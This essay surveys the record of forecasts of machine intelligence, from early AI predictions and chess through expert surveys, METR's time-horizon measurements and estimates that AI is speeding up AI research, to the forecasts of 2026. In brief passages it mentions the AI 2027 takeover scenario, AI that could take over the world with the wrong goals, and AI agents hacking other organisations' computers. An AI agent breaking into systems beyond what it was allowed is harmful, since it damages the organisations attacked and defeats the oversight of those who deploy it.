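Many people in different decades have predicted that machine intelligence would arrive in "about twenty years". Repeating that number isn't always a mistake, because with a constant hazard rate (the same chance of arrival each year until it happens) the expected wait never gets shorter. But Armstrong and Sotala found that a surprisingly large number of forecasters offered no model at all. They may have chosen twenty years only because it is near enough to make the work sound important and far enough away that nobody will check the forecast during their careers.

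The 15 failures are also less informative than they look. Until machine intelligence arrives, every forecast of its arrival must fail when its date passes, while forecasts that it would take longer than that must be correct. If it arrives in 2030, forecasts of 2045 will have been too late, but nobody could have counted that error in 2012.

The predictions are also not independent of one another. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the people in the collection belonged to one of three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The early failures show that a few scientists in one period were too optimistic, which is weak grounds for assuming that anyone who names an early date today must be making the same mistake.

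Credentials would not have helped much in deciding whom to believe at the time. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) compared the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop with the criticisms of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who thought AI researchers were badly wrong about how minds work. They judged that the proposal would have seemed the most reliable estimate available, because the people behind it knew the most about computers. But Dreyfus, an outsider, turned out to be much closer to the truth.

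### When would a computer beat the chess champion?

Chess is a fairer test, because everyone agreed on what counted as success and it has since happened. In 1989 David Levy asked participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would defeat the human world champion. Muehlhauser reports their answers in a post for MIRI, taking them from a 1991 book that Levy co-wrote. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

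| Year named | Number of people |
|---|---|
| 1992–1995 | 13 |
| 1997 | 1 |
| 1998–2009 | 17 |
| 2010–2056 | 11 |
| Never | 1 |

Only one of the 43 named the right year, even though they built chess programs and the event was just eight years away. Thirteen were too early and 29 were too late. The median answer was between 1998 and 2009, so the group as a whole was too pessimistic, though not by much if the median was near the start of that range.

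Forecasters who extended the trend did better. Chess programs had been improving steadily for two decades, and Muehlhauser reports that people who extrapolated this progress, such as Kurzweil in 1990, got almost exactly the right year. The method requires only the best program's rating, the champion's rating and the program's yearly gain. If the program is 320 points below the champion and gains 40 points a year, it should catch up in eight years. If it gains only 30 points a year, it should take a little under eleven, so a moderate error in the rate produces only a moderate error in the date.

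Extrapolation worked because players already had a rating scale that applied to both people and programs, and the champion's rating was the score a program had to beat. Muehlhauser wrote in 2013 that forecasting machine intelligence this way would require a measure with predictable progress and a known score that reliably means machine intelligence has arrived. He knew of no such measure, and without a known endpoint, even a steady trend can't be extrapolated to a date.

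The chess record also shows that reaching a milestone may not mean what forecasters expected. Many early AI researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. Deep Blue won with methods that were of little use for anything else. Anyone who held that belief would have been quite wrong about what came next, even if they had correctly predicted the year of Deep Blue's victory.

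### How the question changes the answer

In the 2017 survey that Yudkowsky cited, asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" made the 50% date 77 years later. The organisers assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't be due to one group being more optimistic. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier.

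The order of the questions is a plausible explanation for the occupation group's later dates, as readers of Yudkowsky's essay suggested. Before the final question, the group had given dates for four particular occupations and for one that they expected machines to take over especially late, so a consistent final answer had to be later still. Or the word "occupations" may have made people think of unemployment and answer more cautiously because the question seemed more political. Yudkowsky thought that people who can't estimate something tend to say whatever seems socially acceptable.

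Researchers repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, and the gap was still there. The table gives the year by which the combined answers implied a 50% chance. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports the original survey, carried out in 2016, and the first row uses the rounded waits of 45 and 120 years from its abstract.

| Year of survey | Machines do every task better | Machines can do every occupation | Gap |
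|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast date for tasks hardly moved, while the date for occupations moved 28 years later. Over the next year, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier. A well-founded estimate should not move by 48 years after one year of news, even though OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the last two surveys gave respondents a good reason to expect faster progress.

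AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected machines to overtake people by 2047 or by 2116, depending on how the question was worded. The answers vary so much with the wording that nobody should treat either date as the experts' opinion. The surveys are still useful for comparing one year with another, as long as the question stays the same, and they show that researchers' views had moved towards earlier dates.

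In other surveys, it is hard to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of who answered. At a 2006 conference for the 50th anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, organisers asked when computers would be able to simulate "every aspect of human intelligence". According to the post for MIRI, 41% answered "never" and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years. Muehlhauser suspected that some people took "every aspect" to include consciousness, and that far fewer would have said "never" if the question had been about replacing people in almost all jobs. In addition, many respondents were college students, not AI experts.

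By contrast, in the interviews he describes from 2011 to 2013, the interviewer asked about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. The 19 experts who answered in full gave a median date of 2035, and a median date of 2025 for a 10% chance. They were a self-selected group with an unusual interest in the subject, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the question.

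### Forecasts that people can now score

Forecasts of particular abilities can be checked much sooner than forecasts of machine intelligence. In the 2016 survey, researchers expected AI to outperform people at translating languages by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026 and driving a truck by 2027. Their date for essays was too late, since chatbots were already writing good ones by 2023. Whether they were right about translation depends on if AI has to outperform an ordinary bilingual person or a professional. The date for trucks is still in the future.

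Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, were much less accurate about mathematics. According to the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The figure comes from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which superforecasters and subject experts gave probabilities, discussed them in teams and then revised them.

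A common way to score such forecasts is the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The 2.3% forecast scores (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, which is nearly the worst possible. A 20% forecast would have scored 0.64.

A single bad score doesn't make someone a bad forecaster. Suppose two people each give probabilities for 43 events, one of which happens. The first says 2.3% every time and the second says 20%. The first has an average score of about 0.023 and the second about 0.054, so the first did better overall despite one terrible miss. That miss is to be expected, since about one in 43 events with a 2.3% probability should happen.

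But forecasts about AI tend to be right or wrong together. If a forecaster underestimates how much companies will spend on computing, or how well a new training method will work, AI may beat her predictions in mathematics, programming and science at once. Ten such misses could all come from one wrong assumption about the speed of progress. They would be good evidence that she underestimated progress in those years, but they wouldn't count as ten separate tests of her judgement.

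Members of Metaculus seem to have made a similar mistake. Between 2021 and 2023, their estimate of the remaining wait for general AI fell from 28 years to 10 because recent progress had surprised them. Nobody can score those estimates yet, so the first may have been too long or the second may be too short.

Some recent forecasts predicted faster progress than has occurred. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people within a few years. Because it described events month by month, readers could start checking it almost immediately. So far, events have moved at about 65% to 75% of the scenario's pace.

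If that ratio stayed the same, events the scenario dates to the end of 2027 would happen between late 2028 and mid-2029. This is not a large error for a scenario that many readers thought absurdly fast. But there is no strong reason to expect the ratio to stay constant. The later events in *AI 2027* depend on AI making research much faster, and a forecaster could be roughly right about the early steps but completely wrong about that speedup. If AI speeds up research less than the scenario assumes, the later dates could slip by decades.

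A forecaster's record also depends on who grades it, because people can disagree about whether even a dated prediction came true. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess a long list of predictions that Kurzweil published in 1999. The volunteers judged the predictions surprisingly good, but Kurzweil's assessment of his own record was very inaccurate, which made Armstrong and colleagues doubt his later predictions.

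### Why a good short-term record is not enough

Someone who accurately predicts AI's next few achievements has had practice only at that task, so her date for machine intelligence may not deserve the same trust. Experts judge badly without feedback, and Armstrong and Sotala add that they do better when the task repeats and when they can break the problem into parts. A forecaster of next year's test results has all of these advantages, but a forecaster of machine intelligence has almost none of them.

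There is also very little long-term record. Only two complete, non-overlapping 30-year periods have passed since the Dartmouth workshop. Testing someone's skill at 30-year forecasts on even ten separate periods would take three centuries.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished *grind*, progress that comes from hard work and money, from *insight*, which needs an unexpected idea. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Video game developers, for example, often release their games late, but their estimates are rarely ridiculous, even though the work is creative. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, because a proof needs insight. If the next few years of AI depend mostly on larger computers and more data, a forecaster can do well by predicting grind. Her record won't show whether an idea is missing, or whether she can predict how long it will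 take to find one.

Two forecasters can agree on every near milestone and still disagree by decades about the date. Suppose one thinks that present methods will lead to machine intelligence by 2032, while the other thinks that these methods will do very well on tests for several years and then stop improving, delaying machine intelligence until after 2070. Both give a 90% chance to AI passing some difficult examination next year. If it passes, then by Bayes' rule the result favours neither forecaster, because both expected it equally. A milestone is more useful for choosing between them if they give it very different probabilities.

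This makes Yudkowsky's question to the panel more useful than it first appears. He asked for the least impressive thing that nobody would achieve within two years, and joked that everyone knew Demis Hassabis, who was in the room, would have DeepMind do anything that wasn't impossible enough. One panellist named the pronoun puzzles. The surprise result on them did not refute that prediction, and Yudkowsky gave the panellist credit for leaving a wide margin.

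Failing this test is a reason to doubt a panellist's ten-year forecast, as Yudkowsky argued. But a correct answer would have shown only that he understood the next two years, which is weak support for a forecast of ten.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested regularly surveying researchers on the question. If researchers also had to say which achievements would change their minds about the date, their answers would show which milestones they disagree about. Others could then check those milestones long before machine intelligence arrived.

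## Has measured progress narrowed the range of dates?

In 2017, nobody could follow AI's general progress on one scale for long. Researchers tested programs on a single skill, such as recognising speech, and wrote a harder test once programs mastered the old one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, created a common scale in 2025 that ranks tasks by how long they take a person. By April 2026, METR's chart had become an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

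METR's chart offers the steady trend that Muehlhauser found missing in 2013, but nobody knows where on it machine intelligence would be.

### What METR measures

A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the model attempt each task six times, fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

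The horizon measures how long tasks take people. The model's own working time is usually several times shorter. The model's 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not its chance on each one. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third.

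A computer can score all of these tasks, and the people METR times are new to the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that would take a new employee two hours, and someone who knew the code might need much less. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across the economy. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that few of the tasks carry a penalty for mistakes and that METR's sample of people was small and biased. He concludes that the chart reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since the same tasks separate weak models from strong ones quite consistently, but his objections make it risky to read the hours literally.

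### Three months or seven

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend. On the new set, the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. On the old set, the doubling times were 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024, so part of the apparent acceleration came from changing the tasks.

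The times for the longest tasks are also the least certain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR put its horizon at 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

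Equal multiples of time may not be equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This could make the trend since 2023 look too fast, because models moved through the easier range during that time.

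A rough check is to measure growth only after the easy stretch. By Lee's figures, OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024. Fourteen months later, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, which implies a doubling every 3.4 months. If its true horizon was only 5 hours, the doubling time was nearly 5 months, and if it was 66 hours, about 2 months. The easy stretch therefore can't explain away the rapid growth, but the measurements are too uncertain to establish its rate.

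On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

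### From 16 hours to a thousand years of work

Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in May 2026 and keeps doubling at a steady rate. A work-month is 167 hours, a little over ten times as long. Reaching it would take about 3.4 doublings, or 14 months if each doubling takes four months.

| Length of task for one person | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A work-month (167 hours) | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
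| A work-year (2,000 hours) | 21 months | 28 months | 49 months |
| A work-decade (20,000 hours) | 31 months | 41 months | 72 months |
| A thousand work-years (2 million hours) | 51 months | 68 months | 119 months |

If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, then in late 2029 they would complete tasks that take a person a decade of work. If the doubling takes seven months, they would reach that point in the spring of 2032. Either date can serve as a forecast of machine intelligence only once someone specifies what length of task would qualify.

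Even at the slowest rate in the table, someone who requires a thousand work-years would forecast a date less than eight years later than someone who requires a work-month. People whose forecasts differ by decades must therefore disagree about something other than task length. They may doubt that the trend will continue, or that any length of task on METR's scale would be enough.

Even some who expect machine intelligence soonest share the second doubt. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, used METR's chart to predict when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coders. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that it was unclear which time horizon corresponded to that point, or whether any finite horizon did. A model might be able to write any exactly specified program, however long, but be unable to decide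 which programs are worth writing.

### Why the trend might not get there

Ord argued in July 2026 that we can never tell from AI mastering one test how many more remain. Calculators took over the arithmetic that once filled half of a mathematician's time, and other programs later took over the algebra. Now AI is proving theorems, but mathematicians also choose which questions to ask and invent concepts that make new questions possible. Ord thought AI had not yet shown that it could do this. There might be one more layer of ability to master, or ten, and he did not claim that AI couldn't master them soon. Someone could have made the same argument before every past success and could still make it just before the last one, so it justifies wide uncertainty but is only a weak reason to expect a late date.

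He is more specific about inputs, arguing that AI companies increased their computing power partly by spending a larger share of their money and by taking chips from other uses, neither of which can continue indefinitely. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, makes a similar point about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that worked. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for this can use ten times as much without buying more chips, but once it uses 50%, it can only double the amount. The post estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but still gave a median estimate of three years until AGI.

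Reinforcement learning also works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Ord contrasts this with running a café, where an AI learning by trial and error might have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés first. METR's November results fit his view, since the models were weakest where nobody could check success automatically. He also thinks machine intelligence may need new concepts. If larger models have not produced extremely powerful AI by the mid-2030s, he would take that as a sign that improving present methods is not enough.

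Companies' records of their own work allow a more direct test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer, succeed at real research tasks. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents' 50% horizon on this work was therefore probably still under four hours in October. By then METR, using cleaner tasks, had already measured another company's model at 16 hours.

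In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes such figures as proof that forecasters have been misled, and says the gap between their charts and real work is widening. He found that, at an 80% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's work grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. The same data look less discouraging at lower success rates. In October the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length they could handle at that success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Naam is right that AI is far less capable at messy work than METR's chart suggests, but a gap that stays the same size delays a date only by the time a few doublings take. The gap would have to keep widening to delay it by decades, and a few months of data can't establish that it will.

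### AI that works on AI

Trends can also speed up. If AI does more of the coding and experiments at an AI company, the next model arrives sooner and does even more of that work. In 2026, METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic trying to find out how far this had gone.

METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main evidence. Anthropic combines the results of many tests into one index, and its models' scores on this index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the extra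 speed. On those figures, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7.

Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic could remove confidential information and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The result also depends on how METR estimates the difficulty of the tests. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that under other assumptions the speed-up ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra speed, it has made progress about 150% faster at the high end but only 8% faster at the low end, which would hardly affect anyone's forecast.

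Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further doubts that METR itself raised. The index covers work that is easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

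In informal polls, Anthropic's employees thought their newest model made them 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticized an earlier survey of Anthropic staff, partly because of its sample size. But even if the employees were right, the company as a whole would not progress 12 times as fast. If AI does half of the work 12 times as fast and can't help with the other half, the whole job takes 54% as long as before, so it gets done only about 1.8 times as fast.

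The slow half may be the part that needs original ideas. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed takes people about $2,500 worth of work. It gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 each, and the best two achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's organiser thought most of the models' ideas were usable, but many were not very original.

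If the pace of progress doubled and then held steady, every expected wait would halve. Someone who thought 10 years of progress remained would now expect 5, and someone who thought 50 remained would expect 25, so the gap between them would shrink from 40 years to 20. If the pace kept rising, the gap would shrink further. But if progress depends on an idea that AI can't help to find, the person who expected 50 years has little reason to change her mind.

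### The forecasts of 2026

The forecasts in the table are for different events, so the dates are only roughly comparable. Most come from Ord's essay for Forethought. The AI Futures Project's forecasts come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), and the last forecast comes from an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in the spring.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
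|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, earlier in 2026 | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030, 80% interval 2027 to after 2050 |
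| Metaculus, July | A first general AI system, by the site's own criteria | Median October 2032 |
| Toby Ord | AI doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals | Median 2038, 80% interval 3 to 100 years |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | AI can do all remote work | Median 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI is better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

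The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel put the chance of that at about 80%, which makes the chance of AGI by 2050 only about 40%.

A single year also leaves out much of Kokotajlo's forecast. He thought 2028 was the most likely year, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Ord notes that people can seem to disagree when they are describing different parts of the same distribution. For example, one person warns that AI might transform the world within a few years, while another says it will more likely take 10 or 20, and Ord believes both claims.

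Kokotajlo's forecast is already out of date, because he helped produce the November figures in the first two rows. His group has repeatedly revised its forecasts. In December 2025 its model put automated coding in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, according to 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. Less than a year later, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic, the whole group expected a milestone harder than automated coding to be reached in 2027. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November.

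Lifland and colleagues tried several other methods, and nearly all gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on either METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures about itself, and an error in either would affect every method that uses it.

### A case for almost no chance by 2032

One sceptic argued in October 2025 that AGI had far less than a 0.1% chance of arriving within seven years, and claimed to be more than 95% sure of this. The sceptic defined AGI as a system that learns from as few examples as people do and is as reliable, adaptable and creative as they are. The sceptic argued that language models mostly memorise, and that they do well on tests because researchers choose questions a computer can grade, but had been of little economic use. Training them to act on a computer would take far more examples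 than anyone had, and the gains from making them larger were running out. AGI would therefore need a new approach, and seven years would be too short to develop it even if somebody found one soon.

A critic replied that language models had gone from an obscure paper in 2018 to passing doctoral examinations in seven years, progress that would have sounded just as unlikely beforehand. The sceptic answered that those seven years had still not produced AGI. A new approach might well take longer than seven years, but the history of language models makes it hard to be 99.9% sure that it will.

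The sceptic's two numbers are also hard to reconcile. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, and AGI would then have a 10% chance of arriving by 2032, the overall chance of AGI by 2032 is at least 0.5%, five times the sceptic's limit of 0.1%. Davidson's method gives about a 1.9% chance of AGI within seven years. Lowering that to 0.1% would require evidence that is 19 times as likely if AGI is more than seven years away as if it is nearer.

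Some of the sceptic's evidence has since become weaker. The sceptic said language models had never produced new scientific insight, but Rodriguez mentions in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that in 2026 AI helped to settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. OpenAI's agents now complete nearly half of its shorter research tasks. The point about skills that a computer can't grade has held up better. Someone who finds it convincing could still reasonably give machine intelligence only a few percent chance of arriving by 2032.

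### What has narrowed?

Hardly anyone now defends Aaronson's figure of a few thousand years, and "late" forecasts have moved much closer. Ord cites Helen Toner, who observed that before ChatGPT, people with long timelines saw no sign of AGI in the next 30 years, but many of them now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20. The medians in the table all fall within about 25 years of one another.

Forecasters' median dates have moved closer together, mainly because the late ones have moved earlier, but individual forecasters' uncertainty has not shrunk nearly as much. Ord's 80% interval covers almost a century, and he gives a 10% chance that the wait will be even longer. Most forecasters are also looking at the same few charts, so they could all be making the same mistake.

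Muehlhauser's two limits from 2013 have not held up equally well. Nothing since then has made it easier to justify 70% confidence that AI is more than 100 years away, and none of the forecasts in the table comes close to that.

His other limit was 70% confidence in arrival within 30 years, or by 2043. Kokotajlo had already exceeded it before November, with a 76% chance of arrival by January 2037. Ord is still below it. His chance of arrival by 2043 is about 57% if his probability between 2038 and his 90% date is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale of waiting time.

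Whether Kokotajlo's confidence is justified depends mostly on whether present methods are enough. Suppose the chance of machine intelligence by 2043 is 95% if they are and 30% if they are not. A forecaster can then go above 70% only if she is more than about 60% sure that present methods are enough. In 2013 nobody had a good reason to be that sure of any method. The steady growth in time horizons is now a reason for confidence, though the models' poor results on tasks that need judgement still leave room for doubt. The limit no longer rules out a confident early forecast, but anyone who makes one still has to explain why the progress will extend to work that nobody can check automatically.

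### Would anyone recognise a warning?

Yudkowsky also predicted in his 2017 essay that no result would persuade everyone that machine intelligence was close until it had arrived.

The reactions to METR's results fit this so far. When METR published its figure for Mythos Preview in May 2026, many people on Twitter panicked. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that the chart covers only software, and that the model was close to the existing trend on a broader index. In November, METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecasts of several people who follow AI closely. Two weeks later, Naam argued that forecasters had overestimated AI.

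The AI Futures Project had not expected the speed-up and had to revise its forecast substantially. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he had already made his major revisions and was surprised that so many people were surprised. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were now overreacting.

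Choosing a warning sign beforehand does not guarantee agreement on whether it has appeared, either. Anthropic had named one, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it said it did not believe its models had reached this point. After METR's report, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought they apparently had. METR's best guesses imply that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, slightly below the twofold threshold, but the uncertainty extends well above and below that threshold.

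So Yudkowsky has been right for nine years, but this only weakly supports his prediction. We would have seen the same arguments if machine intelligence were still fifty years away, because then nobody ought to have accepted any of these results as decisive. We also can't use his prediction to judge how close machine intelligence is, since he expected people to disagree both long before it arrived and just before.

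People have also begun to act without agreeing about the date. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for all the leading companies to slow down. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. Amodei was responding to a series of incidents in which AI agents had hacked into other organisations' computers, and people could see that this was dangerous whenever they expected machine intelligence to arrive.
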